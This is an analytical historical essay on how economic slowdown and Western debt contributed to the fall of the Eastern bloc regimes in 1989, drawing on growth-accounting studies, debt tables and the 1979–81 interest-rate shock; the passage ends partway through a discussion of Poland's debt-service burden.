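# Economic stagnation and hard-currency debt as preconditions of the Eastern bloc's collapse

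## The states that fell in 1989 and what counts as a precondition

In 1989 the communist parties of six European states allied to the Soviet Union (Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania) lost their monopoly of power or agreed to give it up. The Soviet Union itself dissolved in December 1991. Growth in these countries had been slowing for some fifteen years before 1989, and several of their governments had run up debts to Western banks and governments that their exports could not service. Explanations of the collapse usually emphasize this economic weakness. In *What happened in Eastern Europe*, the sociologist Daniel Chirot (1990) put the economy first among the underlying causes, as the most visible reason for the collapse but certainly not the only one. Scholars disagree about how much of the collapse it explains.

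The bloc consisted of the Soviet Union and these six allies, which shared a military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, and a trade organisation, Comecon. Yugoslavia also had a communist government but did not belong to the bloc, although some datasets include it.

### Planned economies and hard currency

In each of these states the government owned nearly all industry, banking and foreign trade. Planners set output targets for every enterprise and allotted it the money, materials and workers to meet them. They also fixed prices, which therefore did not respond to shortages or gluts. According to *Economies in Transition*, from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, managers had little room to respond to changing conditions and went on making what the plan called for, whether or not anyone wanted it. Basic goods were cheap but not always available. The communist party allowed no rival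 to compete for office. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle argues in *The Fall of the Wall* that every economic problem became a problem for the state because the state ran the economy, and that every criticism fell on the party because party and state were one. Raising food prices was therefore a political act. In Poland, a sudden increase in 1980 helped set off the strikes from which the independent trade union Solidarity emerged.

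Planning is also why Polish złoty and East German marks bought nothing in the West. A foreign firm that accepted złoty could not freely spend them in Poland, because the plan had already assigned most goods to other users, and could not sell them at a market rate, because the government set the exchange rate. Western sellers and lenders wanted hard currency, meaning money accepted anywhere, such as dollars or West German marks. A bloc state could earn hard currency by exporting to the West, or borrow it, but could not issue it. Trade surpluses with other Comecon members did not help, because those members paid in a unit of account that bought nothing in the West either.

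Western loans, which ran to tens of billions of dollars by the late 1980s, were a different kind of burden from money owed at home, because a government can in the last resort print its own currency. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that to repay dollars, planners had to find goods that Western customers would buy or raise prices at home, which tended to cause discontent. Individual citizens were short of hard currency too. On 6 November 1989 the East German government published a draft law offering its people thirty days of foreign travel a year and the right to exchange their money for 15 West German marks, once a year. Hertle reports that demonstrators that day chanted "Around the world in thirty days—without money".

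### From the Polish strikes to December 1989

The dates for 1988 come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Poland's March Toward Democracy*. Those for 1989 come mainly from *The Curtain Rises*, a calendar the Los Angeles Times printed that December, and those for the last days of the year come from a chronology by Indiana University Libraries. The two 1989 sources differ by a day or two in places.

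- April 1988: Polish workers struck for two weeks over price rises, in the first major labour unrest since the government imposed martial law in 1981.
- August 1988: During a second wave of strikes, Polish leaders met Lech Wałęsa, the head of the outlawed Solidarity, and offered talks.
- 6 February to 5 April 1989: Government and Solidarity held the Round Table talks, which ended in an agreement to legalise the union and hold elections.
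- 11 February: Hungary's ruling party approved the creation of independent parties.
- 2 May: Hungary began to dismantle the barbed wire on its border with Austria.
- 4 and 18 June: Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in Poland's new Senate and all 161 seats open to it in the lower house, by the count of the European Parliament (2009).
- Early July: The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, ruled out the use of force against the allies.
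- 24 August: Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister of Poland.
- 10 September: Hungary opened its Austrian border to East Germans, who left for West Germany in their thousands.
- 9 October: Some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass.
- 18 October: Egon Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as East German leader.
- 9 November: East Germany opened the Berlin Wall.
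- 10 November: Todor Zhivkov resigned after 35 years as leader of Bulgaria.
- 17 to 30 November: Police in Prague beat student protesters, crowds of up to half a million followed, the Czechoslovak party leadership resigned, and parliament ended the party's leading role.
- 10 December: Czechoslovakia's first government without a communist majority in 41 years took office.
- 25 December: Soldiers executed Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his wife.
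- 29 December: The playwright Václav Havel, a prisoner until May, became president of Czechoslovakia.

Communist rule ended quite differently across the six states. The Polish and Hungarian parties negotiated, while the East German and Czechoslovak leaderships gave way to crowds. In Bulgaria the party changed its own leader and a month later promised free elections. Romania was the only state where the change came by violence. Because "collapse" has to cover all six, it can mean only that the communist party lost its guaranteed monopoly of power, by whatever route.

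### Preconditions, precipitants and triggers

Historians of earlier revolutions developed terms for sorting causes by how fast they act. Harry Eckstein's *On the Etiology of Internal Wars* (1965) separated preconditions from precipitants and urged scholars to study preconditions by comparing many cases. It also called for attention to obstacles, the forces that prevent an uprising where grievances are plentiful. This is good advice for studying the Eastern bloc, where the most obvious obstacle was the Soviet army.

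In *The Causes of the English Revolution* (1972), the British historian Lawrence Stone divided the causes of the English civil war into preconditions (1529–1629), precipitants (1629–39) and triggers (1640–42). According to the passages quoted in *Tocqueville on 1789*, a chapter in Welch (2006), the preconditions made some redistribution of political power "almost inevitable" but left open whether it would come by peaceful evolution, upheaval or force of arms. The precipitants then made a breakdown probable, and the triggers, a run of short-term and partly accidental events, made it certain. A precondition can therefore make *some* change very likely while doing little to determine which change, and the same could be true of debt. A government that cannot pay its creditors has to do something, but that might be austerity (cuts in consumption, subsidies or investment to free resources for payment),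 a rescheduling agreement that postpones the payments, or political reform, rather than collapse.

When a driver has not replaced the tyres for years, the worn tread is a precondition of a skid. The tread changes slowly and makes a skid more likely on every trip, but it doesn't determine on which trip the skid happens. Heavy rain is the precipitant, and a dog running into the road, which makes the driver brake hard, is the trigger.

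Slow growth and debt to the West, which built up from the early 1970s, are possible preconditions of the bloc's collapse. A possible precipitant is Gorbachev's withdrawal, between 1986 and 1989, of the Soviet promise to keep allied parties in power. The trigger that opened the Berlin Wall is among the best documented, and Hertle reconstructed it from East German archives and some 200 interviews. On the afternoon of 9 November, Krenz handed the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, a draft of new travel rules that Schabowski had never read. Officials had planned to release it at 4 a.m. the next day. The rules still required a visa and a passport, and only four million East Germans had passports. At a televised press conference that evening, journalists asked when the rules would take effect. Schabowski glanced at the paper and answered that they applied immediately. Western broadcasters reported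 an open border while the gates were still shut, and crowds went to see. At 11.30 p.m. the passport officers at one crossing, who had no orders and feared for their lives, stopped checking papers.

The historian Paul Christianson (1976), in a reappraisal also titled *The Causes of the English Revolution*, objected that the logic of Stone's scheme works only if one assumes that the revolution was inevitable, an assumption Stone seemed to want to avoid. The objection is strong against the sequence as a whole, because a historian who knows the outcome can always arrange earlier events so that it seems first possible, then probable, then certain. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a given condition made a given outcome more likely, because other cases could show that claim to be false.

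Another objection is that only triggers are causes. Tim Harris, a historian of Stuart Britain, attributes this view to "revisionist" scholars, who stress that civil war remained avoidable until quite late, and he partly agrees with them. Harris would name Charles I's decision to raise his standard at Nottingham in August 1642 as the literal cause of the war. But he adds that this leaves out why the king made that choice and why the situation was so volatile when he did. Schabowski's answer similarly leaves out why East Germany could not correct his misreading of a paper the next morning, as a secure state would have done. Explaining that requires going back further than 9 November.

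### The trap of hindsight

Tracing the causes further back risks making the collapse look inevitable. Hertle quotes the sociologist Reinhard Bendix's warning against "retrospective determinism", the habit of viewing events "as if everything had to come about as it ultimately did come about". Timothy Garton Ash, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2009, traces "the illusions of retrospective determinism" to the philosopher Henri Bergson. He links them to what psychologists call hindsight bias, the tendency to rate the outcome that happened as more probable than alternatives that seemed real at the time. One such alternative was a massacre in Leipzig on 9 October. The authorities had mobilised a force of eight thousand and told hospitals to prepare beds.

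People at the time did not see the collapse coming. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, quoted by Seymour Martin Lipset in an essay from the National Endowment for Democracy (2010), called this "a dismal failure of political science". Zbigniew Brzezinski, one of the few analysts to predict the end of communism, still considered East Germany stable, as Hertle points out. On 24 November 1989, with the Wall already open, a Romanian party congress rejected reform and re-elected Ceaușescu, a month before his death. Surprise on this scale is some evidence that collapse was not very probable, but it is weak evidence because these governments hid their accounts, which kept outsiders from seeing their weaknesses.

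Hertle also warns against the opposite mistake of treating history as a series of accidents. In Hertle's judgement, the structural crisis narrowed the East German leaders' choices in the autumn of 1989 but did not determine the course of events. This position is sensible, but it leaves open how much the crisis narrowed those choices.

### What exactly is in question

Stagnation and debt may have made collapse probable within a decade or so, or they may have mattered only once something else had changed. Arguments about this often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence.

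Calling stagnation and debt preconditions of the collapse can mean three things. The first is that they were necessary, which a single regime that fell without them would refute. The second is that they were sufficient, so that any regime with both would fall within the period. One stagnant, indebted regime that survived would refute this. The third is that they made collapse more likely. This can be true even if they were neither necessary nor sufficient, just as worn tyres make a skid more likely although new tyres can skid on ice and most trips on worn tyres end safely. No single case can refute the third claim. Testing it requires comparing regimes, and the six allied states that fell within months of one another are not independent cases, because each was watching the others.

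A factor can also raise the probability of collapse without making collapse probable. The hazard, *h*, is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during that year. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of a fall within ten years is 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰. In an invented example, a hazard of 2 per cent a year gives an 18 per cent chance of a fall over the decade. If debt doubles the hazard to 4 per cent, that chance rises to 34 per cent. Debt would then be a serious cause of collapse, but the regime would still be more likely to survive the decade than to fall. Even odds over ten years require a hazard of nearly 7 per cent.

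The economy may have mattered only once something else had changed. Debt, for example, may have done little to endanger a regime while Soviet troops stood ready to rescue it, and a great deal once they did not. The historian Padraic Kenney, as reported by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, similarly cautions that people who had put up with an inefficient economy for decades do not suddenly march because they cannot queue for bad chicken one more time. That is a good argument against poor living standards as the trigger. It is a weaker argument against them as a precondition, because a discontented person may stay at home for years and go out only when enough others have, as threshold models of revolt propose.

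East Germany has drawn the sharpest disagreement. The historian Stephen Kotkin likened it to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. Garton Ash replied in The New York Review of Books that a state, unlike a bank, can live with heavy debts for a long time, and that with continued Soviet backing East Germany could have lasted many more years, though miserable and crisis-torn. On that view, the debt mattered because Moscow had changed its mind about backing the regime. But according to Hertle, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union's economic problems had forced him into political reforms and altered relations with the allies. If so, Moscow's change of policy was itself partly a product of Soviet stagnation, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

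## Why growth slowed in the planned economies

The planned economies grew quickly at first, then slowed. By official figures, national income in the Soviet Union and its six allies rose by an average of 9.1 per cent a year between 1956 and 1960 and 6.2 per cent between 1961 and 1965, as Marques Gomes (2023) recounts in *The collapse of Real Socialism in Eastern Europe*. Those figures are too high, but both the early growth and the slowdown were real. Eastern European economists said at the time that growth had slowed because their countries had relied mainly on putting more workers, machines and raw materials to use, and were running out of more to add. Economists call this kind of growth extensive, as distinct from intensive growth, in which the same workers and machines produce more.

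Most later scholars accepted some version of that explanation. Recent work suggests that it is incomplete, because several governments also stopped investing enough in the 1980s.

### Growing by adding inputs

Economists separate the two kinds of growth with a method called growth accounting:

output growth = productivity growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

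Capital is the stock of machinery, buildings and other structures, and labour is best measured in hours worked. The capital and labour shares add up to one and express how strongly output responds to each input. If the capital share is 0.4, then 10 per cent more capital raises output by about 4 per cent. In a market economy, economists can estimate the shares from profits and wages. In a planned economy, planners set wages and prices by decree, so economists have to assume the shares, and 0.4 for capital is a common choice. Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth, so any error in the figures for capital or labour also affects the figure for productivity.

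Suppose a hypothetical country has a capital stock worth two years' output. Each year it invests 24 per cent of its output, which adds 12 per cent to the stock, while 4 per cent of the stock wears out. Capital therefore grows by 8 per cent a year. If hours worked grow by 2 per cent and productivity by 1 per cent, and capital and labour have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, output grows by 1 + (0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 2) = 5.4 per cent.

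Capital is growing faster than output, so over the following decades the stock rises until it is worth three years' output. Investing 24 per cent of output now equals only 8 per cent of the stock, and half of that replaces what wears out, so capital growth drops to 4 per cent. If the country has also run out of extra workers, output grows by 1 + (0.4 × 4) + 0 = 2.6 per cent. Growth has halved, although the saving rate and productivity growth have not changed. To restore the old rate of capital growth, the country would have to invest 36 per cent of its output and consume less.

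The economist Domenico Mario Nuti (1984), in *Economic Crisis in Eastern Europe*, put investment in the Eastern bloc at 30 to 40 per cent of national income by the mid-1970s, with a peak of 45 per cent in Poland in 1975. But the amount of capital needed per unit of output still rose across the region.

### Workers, factories and shortages

The easiest growth came from moving workers from farms to factories. Many farm workers added little to output, and they became more productive as soon as they took factory jobs. Czechoslovak agriculture lost a quarter of its workforce in the late 1950s. But a country can make this shift only once. Agriculture's share of Hungarian output fell from 37 per cent in 1950 to 23 per cent in 1970 and then stopped falling (Vonyó and Klein 2019, *Why did socialist economies fail?*). In Poland the share halved to 24 per cent by 1980 and then rose.

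New workers were also becoming scarce. Population growth had slowed in the late 1950s and the 1960s, so fewer young people entered work in the 1970s. Governments meanwhile shortened the working week, extended maternity benefits and let women retire early. These popular measures reduced the hours worked.

Much of the new industrial capacity yielded little. In *Picking Winners?*, Cokić (2026) compared investment and trade in the bloc and Yugoslavia from the 1960s to the 1980s. Most of these countries put between 30 and 60 per cent of their investment into industry, where they favoured metals, mining and chemicals regardless of what each country was relatively good at producing. A 1 per cent rise in the ratio of investment to existing capital was associated with a 2.6 per cent rise in total trade that year, probably because enterprises were importing machinery, but the effect had faded by the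 second year. Exports grew only after two or three years, when the new capacity was ready, and that effect weakened too. Cokić concludes that the problem, particularly after 1973, was misallocation rather than too much investment. The estimates are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because trade was already rising the year before investment did.

Some investment produced nothing. Nuti described spending spread over more and more unfinished projects, and expensive imported machines that rusted and became obsolete while they sat uninstalled. Money spent on a half-built steelworks may count as capital even though the steelworks produces no steel, so it appears in growth accounting as low productivity.

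The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why managers began so many projects. A firm has a *soft budget constraint* if it can expect the state to cover its losses instead of having to close. Its manager then has little reason to refuse a machine because it is expensive or a project because it may fail. Every manager therefore asks for as much as possible, and total demand exceeds what the economy can supply. The resulting shortages lead managers to hoard materials, which makes the shortages worse. Shortages also weaken the incentive to improve products, because customers who have queued for a tractor will take whichever one they are offered.

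Shortages spread from one enterprise to the next. Nuti pointed out that a missing component worth one rouble could disrupt a whole chain of deliveries, and that the damage grew as production became more complex. Enterprises protected themselves by making their own parts, and so gave up the advantages of specialisation.

Kornai's account is persuasive about why planned economies were wasteful, but it is less useful for explaining why they slowed down, because budget constraints were also soft in the 1950s, when growth was fast. Grieveson, Holzner and Jovanović (2024) observe in *The jockey, horse and racetrack revisited* that a system that was merely inefficient would not have lasted for decades, so something specific to the later period must have mattered as well.

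A change in technology is one possible explanation for the slowdown. Broadberry and Klein (2011), in *When and why did eastern European economies begin to fail?*, compared output per industrial worker in Czechoslovakia and the United Kingdom between 1921 and 1991. Czechoslovak workers produced about two-thirds as much as British workers between the wars and about three-quarters by the early 1960s. The figure later fell to around one-third, with the decline accelerating sharply during the 1980s. They argue that central planning coped well enough with mass production, in which factories make long runs of a standard product, but could not adapt to the later flexible methods that let manufacturers switch quickly between products.

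The fall is striking, especially in one of the bloc's most industrial countries, but it could have happened even while Czechoslovak workers were producing more each year. The ratio would drop this far in twenty-five years if Czechoslovak productivity grew, on average, about three percentage points a year more slowly than British productivity.

### Why official growth figures run high

Any account of the slowdown depends on statistics, and the official ones are unreliable. Bloc governments reported net material product, which left out many services and so would have differed from gross domestic product (GDP) even if everyone had counted honestly. The figures were also biased upward.

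Much of it was hidden inflation. Suppose a factory slightly alters a lathe, calls it a new model and charges 20 per cent more. If the lathe cuts metal no better than the old one, this is a price rise, but statisticians who accepted the factory's description recorded it as 20 per cent more output. Suppliers facing fixed prices could have much the same effect by using cheaper materials. Vonyó and Klein add that governments sometimes revised past investment figures downwards, especially in Poland, which made current investment look better by comparison. They also suspect enterprises of exaggerating how fast their equipment wore out to claim more money for replacements.

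Some of the data were worse than others. Cokić considers the trade figures fairly reliable, since officials needed to know how much Western currency they had, but thinks the investment figures were more likely to be exaggerated because governments liked to boast about new capacity.

Western researchers avoided relying on the prices by counting physical output, such as tonnes of steel, and weighting each sector by estimates of what its output really cost to produce. The best-known estimates came from the Research Project on National Income in East Central Europe. Vonyó and Klein use its estimates for GDP and add their own for capital. Their figures for Hungary, as average annual percentages, are as follows.

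| Hungary | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income, official (net material product) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| National income, Western estimate (GDP) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Capital stock, official | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Capital stock, revised | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| People employed | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Hours worked | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |

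In the official series, Hungarian growth held up well until the end of the 1970s and then suddenly collapsed. In the Western series, it had already fallen by almost half in the 1970s. The official error shrank over time for income growth but increased for capital growth. By the 1980s the government was overstating income growth only slightly, but it was reporting three times as much capital growth as Vonyó and Klein find.

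### The fall in investment

That last discrepancy matters because many earlier researchers had combined corrected figures for output with official figures for capital. Doing this for Hungary in the 1980s, with employment as the measure of labour, gives productivity growth of 0.9 − (0.4 × 3.9) − (0.6 × −0.5), or about −0.4 per cent a year. This makes it look as if Hungary kept adding capital and got less and less out of it. With the revised capital stock and hours worked, the same calculation gives 0.9 − (0.4 × 1.3) − (0.6 × −1.6), or about +1.3 per cent. The difference is even larger for Poland, where the estimate rises from about −1.8 to about +1.2 per cent. Vonyó and Klein conclude that the productivity collapse reported for these countries was at least partly a statistical illusion.

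The study covers Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland from 1950 to 1989. It estimates construction from the supply of building materials. For the early decades, it uses estimates of machinery based on domestic production plus net imports. For the years after 1965, it estimates machinery by subtracting consumption, military spending, research and construction from everything the economy used at home. It calculates each year's capital stock by adding that year's investment to the previous year's stock and deducting wear. For the years from about 1970, it assumes that 2.5 per cent of structures and 7.5 per cent of equipment wore out annually. Other plausible rates made little difference to the results.

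Machinery investment fell steeply in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In Poland it was 56 per cent lower in 1989 than in 1975. Between 1977 and 1984 it fell by 42 per cent in Hungary and 47 per cent in Czechoslovakia, although investment there had almost recovered by 1989. Construction held up much better, partly because governments kept building housing and, in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, nuclear power stations.

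The next table gives a sense of how much this mattered. It uses Vonyó and Klein's growth accounting figures to break down the fall in yearly GDP growth between the 1970s and the 1980s, in percentage points. The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Fall in growth | From slower capital growth | From labour | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
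| Hungary | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Poland | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Slower capital growth accounts for about half of the slowdown in each country. In Hungary and Poland, nearly all the rest came from people working fewer hours, which was not entirely a failure, since workers wanted shorter weeks. The Polish labour figure is rather uncertain because Vonyó and Klein assume that strikes reduced working time by 5 per cent in 1989, which alone lowers the growth of hours by about half a percentage point a year over the decade.

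The older explanation, declining productivity growth, still holds for the earlier slowdown. Productivity growth in Hungary halved from 2.4 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.2 per cent in the 1970s, and in Czechoslovakia it had already fallen from 2.8 per cent in the 1950s to 1.3 per cent in the 1960s. Declining productivity growth therefore accounts for much of the slowdown before 1980, while a shortage of inputs accounts for most of it afterwards.

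The data that Grieveson and colleagues analyse point the same way. They work at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, known as wiiw, which has followed these economies since the 1970s and recently released its historical figures as the wiiw COMECON Dataset. The timing of the slowdown varied:

- **Hungary:** Growth slowed clearly from the late 1970s. Investment shrank in every year from 1980 to 1985, and of the main branches of production only agriculture and forestry escaped the slowdown.
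- **Romania:** The slowdown began earlier, from a higher rate of growth.
- **Poland:** Output shrank sharply at the start of the 1980s and began growing again in 1984.
- **Soviet Union:** Consumption and investment together grew strongly in the 1960s, then more slowly in the 1970s and more slowly still in the 1980s.

The dataset divides national income into private consumption, public consumption and accumulation (investment plus additions to stocks) for Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. Growth in accumulation slowed from decade to decade in all five. Between 1980 and 1988 accumulation fell in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, although East German construction output rose by almost 44 per cent. Consumption growth did not slow as consistently. Private consumption grew faster in the 1970s than in the 1960s in East Germany and Poland, so conditions for households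 there did not steadily worsen from 1970 onwards. These series rest largely on the countries' own statistics, which are usually biased upward, so a recorded fall in investment is probably real.

Vonyó and Klein attribute the fall to pressure from abroad. Fuel and foreign credit became more expensive around 1980, and governments responded with austerity, cutting spending on machinery as they tried to protect consumption and housing. If this is right, debt was one of the causes of stagnation in the 1980s, and treating the two as independent preconditions of the collapse would exaggerate their combined effect.

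Even if low investment slowed growth in the 1980s, central planning may still be partly to blame. Poland more than doubled its machinery investment between 1970 and 1975. If the factories it equipped had produced goods that Western customers wanted, the government would have had less need for austerity later. Low returns in the 1970s could therefore have helped cause low investment in the 1980s. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept investment high throughout the 1980s. Most studies find that Soviet productivity was falling by then, which a lack of investment does not explain well.

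### Slower growth, decline and the gap with the West

Stagnation in these economies mostly meant slow growth rather than contraction. Nuti reported that in 1981, a bad year, official growth was still 3.1 per cent in the Soviet Union, 2.1 per cent in Romania and 1.8 per cent in Hungary, though only 0.2 per cent in Czechoslovakia. In Poland, the great exception, national income fell by 15 per cent that year, and Vonyó and Klein note that the country's GDP per person was lower in 1989 than in 1980.

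Slow growth could still feel like decline, because a country that must export more and import less to pay its creditors has less left for use at home. Vonyó and Klein find that the total available for domestic consumption and investment effectively stagnated even where GDP kept rising.

Living standards in Eastern Europe rose faster after 1945 than ever before, as Vonyó points out in an article for Bocconi University. Yet the region fell behind the market economies of the West, even though a poorer region might have hoped to catch up by copying existing technology.

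*War and socialism* (Vonyó, 2017) compared 24 European countries, allowing for how poor each had been, how much it invested and how far education had improved. It found that the East lagged in the 1950s and 1960s mainly because it invested relatively little and had lost so many people in the war, rather than because of planning. The planned economies did worse because of their relative inefficiency only after the post-war boom. This is consistent with the later finding that scarce inputs drove the slowdown of the 1980s, since the planned economies could be less efficient than their neighbours throughout that period and still slow down for another reason.

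Western Europe also slowed after the oil shock of 1973, so a slowdown alone is not evidence against planning. The Eastern slowdown came later, probably because Soviet oil prices rose only gradually. According to Grieveson and colleagues, Hungary and Yugoslavia mostly grew faster than the United States and the world as a whole until the early 1980s. By the mid-1980s, growth was recovering in the West but not in the East.

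Southern Europe is perhaps the fairest comparison, because Greece, Portugal and Spain were also relatively poor after the war. Vonyó and Klein find that these three countries and Italy invested a larger share of their income than Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in every decade except the 1970s, when Hungary and Poland were investing with borrowed money. In the 1980s the investment gap widened sharply, and Southern Europe pulled ahead.

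## How Western borrowing became unpayable

Hungary and Poland could invest so much in the 1970s because Western banks lent to them cheaply. *Estimating Soviet Bloc Debt* (1980), a set of American estimates written for NATO, put the bloc's debt to the West at $8.4 billion at the end of 1971 and $77.1 billion at the end of 1979. By 1982 Poland and Romania were rescheduling their debts, and Hungary had joined the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and was borrowing from it.

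Most Eastern bloc countries did not owe much relative to their economies. But they could pay their debts only with the little they earned from exports to the West, and by 1981 the interest rate on their loans had roughly tripled.

### Borrowing to build export industries

After the oil-price rise of 1973, the oil-exporting states deposited much of their new income in Western banks, which needed borrowers. According to Tyson's *The debt crisis and adjustment responses in Eastern Europe* (1986), West European banks found the communist governments especially attractive and kept lending to them after American banks began to lose interest. The interest rate was about 6 per cent a year, a figure Grieveson and colleagues take from Schmidt's *Hard currency indebtedness of the developed socialist countries* (1985). American consumer prices rose by about 7 per cent a year over the decade, so the loans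 cost almost nothing in real terms.

The economist Branko Milanović writes in *How China escaped, and Eastern Europe was felled by, the Volcker shock* that the governments hoped to use the money to buy Western machinery and build factories. The loans would pay for themselves because the factories' output would either be exported to the West or replace imports. Poland had the clearest programme of this kind, under Edward Gierek, who became party leader in 1970. Governments also preferred borrowing to foreign investment because they could spend borrowed money as they liked, for instance on poorer regions or consumption. But, as Tyson points out, an investor shares the loss if a project fails, whereas a bank still expects its interest.

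A factory built with a $100 million loan at 6 per cent interest had to earn or save $6 million of hard currency a year just to cover the interest. Much of the borrowed money did not go into factories. Governments wanted their people to eat more meat, and Poland held meat prices steady while wages rose quickly, so demand exceeded supply. Farmers raised more animals than domestic grain could feed, and the state imported the rest of the feed. A 1981 wiiw study, quoted by Grieveson and colleagues, attributed more than a third of Poland's $20 billion debt at the end of 1979 to Western grain. Some of the meat was exported, but most of the spending on grain did not help repay the loans.

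The bloc's debt grew fastest in 1974 and 1975, by more than 50 per cent a year. The next table gives each country's debt in billions of dollars. Gross debt is everything a country owed abroad, and net debt is gross debt minus the country's deposits in Western banks. The figures for 1971 and 1979 come from NATO and have a margin of error of about 10 per cent. Those for 1981 come from Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, as cited in the article *Eastern Europe*. They are probably net, judging by the low figures for Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

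| Year-end debt, $ billion | 1971 gross | 1971 net | 1979 gross | 1979 net | 1981 (probably net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Czechoslovakia | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| East Germany | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Hungary | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Poland | 1.1 | 0.8 | 21.1 | 20.0 | over 22 |
| Romania | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Soviet Union | 1.8 | 0.6 | 17.2 | 10.2 | – |

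Comecon's two banks owed another $5.2 billion in 1979. One of them had raised $2.5 billion for a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union's allies agreed to pay for the pipeline's Western pipe and equipment in return for gas.

### Why the exports did not come

Milanović argues that the new factories earned less than the interest on the loans that financed them, and that some may have lost money. Managers used to shortages at home had little practice making goods for customers who had a choice. Tyson explains that Comecon countries distinguished "hard" goods, which they could usually sell in the West without a large discount, from "soft" goods, which were of poor quality or made to the specifications of a buyer within the bloc. Farm products were among the few goods that met Western standards, but they were also needed at home.

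The trade figures were already poor before interest rates peaked. Between 1975 and 1978 the hard-currency trade deficits of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary grew, and Poland's shrank by 30 per cent. Over the same years, according to Tyson, Brazil cut its trade deficit by 42 per cent, South Korea by 48 per cent and Mexico by 76 per cent.

Several governments devalued their currencies to increase exports. Grieveson and colleagues test whether this worked, using data on the bloc and Yugoslavia from 1960 to 1990. In 172 yearly observations from eight countries, a 1 per cent rise in French GDP, used as a proxy for Western incomes, was associated with a 3.3 per cent rise in exports paid for in hard currency. The exchange rate made no measurable difference. Imports likewise followed domestic GDP and not the exchange rate (105 observations). But a 1 per cent fall in the currency was associated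 with a rise of about 0.8 per cent in domestic prices (127 observations).

Devaluation plausibly did little, because planners decided what to export and the goods were already cheap. But the exchange-rate data are poor. They show the Hungarian forint losing about four-fifths of its value in 1976 and the Polish złoty losing 96 per cent in 1982. Falls that large probably reflect, at least in part, officials replacing one accounting rate with another, which need not have changed the prices exporters faced. The estimated response of exports to Western incomes is probably too high. Grieveson and colleagues measure exports in current dollars and French GDP in constant prices, and they do not remove trends common to all the countries. Both series generally rose, so some of the apparent effect of Western demand is dollar inflation and the general growth of trade.

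They also find that bad harvests hurt. In 1972 and 1975, when spring and summer were nearly 1.5°C warmer than the long-term average, grain production in the bloc and Yugoslavia was between 13 and 27 per cent below its average for the 1970s and 1980s. Across 152 observations from 1969 to 1989, each extra degree in August was associated with a country harvesting about 1.2 million tonnes less. Hot spring weather seems to have reduced harvests too. For the six allies alone (111 observations), a better harvest was associated with a better balance of food exports to food imports, but this relationship was weak or absent once the Soviet Union was included.

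The weather results are fragile. The study tests eight months separately, and only August stands out. If the tests were independent and temperature had no effect, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one month would appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The harvest figures are in tonnes, which gives the Soviet Union heavy weight, and the study uses temperatures in Ukraine to represent the whole country. The worst years also came well before the debt crisis. Poor harvests probably explain some of the borrowing, particularly Poland's, better than they explain why the debts later became unpayable.

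### The interest-rate shock of 1979–81

A simple equation describes how a debt changes from one year to the next:

D(next year) = D(1 + r) − X

Here D is the debt, r is the interest rate and X is the hard-currency surplus before interest, which is what the country earns abroad minus what it spends on imports. During the 1970s X was usually negative, because the country borrowed to import more than it could pay for, and the debt grew by the deficit as well as the interest. To stop the debt growing, a country needs a surplus equal to the interest, or X = rD.

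Suppose a country owes $10 billion, exports $5 billion a year to the West and imports $4.4 billion, leaving a surplus of $0.6 billion. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the surplus covers the interest and the debt stays at $10 billion. At 19 per cent, the interest is $1.9 billion and the debt rises to $11.3 billion in the first year. After five years it is $19.5 billion, despite a trade surplus every year. To hold the debt at $10 billion, the country would need to raise its surplus to $1.9 billion. If it cannot export more, it has to cut its imports by 30 per cent.

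The rise in interest rates began in the United States, where the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker from 1979, was trying to stop inflation. *Why did socialism collapse?* (wiiw, 2024) reports that the Fed's policy rate rose from around 5 per cent in 1977 to 19 per cent in 1981. Most bank loans had floating rates, which banks adjusted regularly to match their own borrowing costs, so the increase applied to old loans as well as new ones. Much of the debt was also short-term, and countries had to keep replacing it with new loans at current rates.

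Some of the debt carried lower rates. Western governments had guaranteed or provided about a fifth of the bloc's loans in 1979, and NATO assumed that these carried fixed rates of around 7 per cent. If a fifth of the debt in the example costs 7 per cent and the rest 19 per cent, the average is 16.6 per cent and the debt reaches $17.4 billion after five years. Rates also fell after 1981, so the example is harsher than what most borrowers faced.

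Poland was in trouble before interest rates peaked. The debt-service ratio, the usual measure of a country's debt burden, divides the interest and principal due in a year by that year's convertible-currency exports. NATO's version, which leaves out the principal of short-term debt, rose in Poland from 15 per cent in 1972 to 92 per cent in 1979. By then 85 cents of every dollar Poland borrowed went to servicing existing debt, compared with about 35 cents in 1973–76, so Poland could keep paying only as long as banks kept lending it more.

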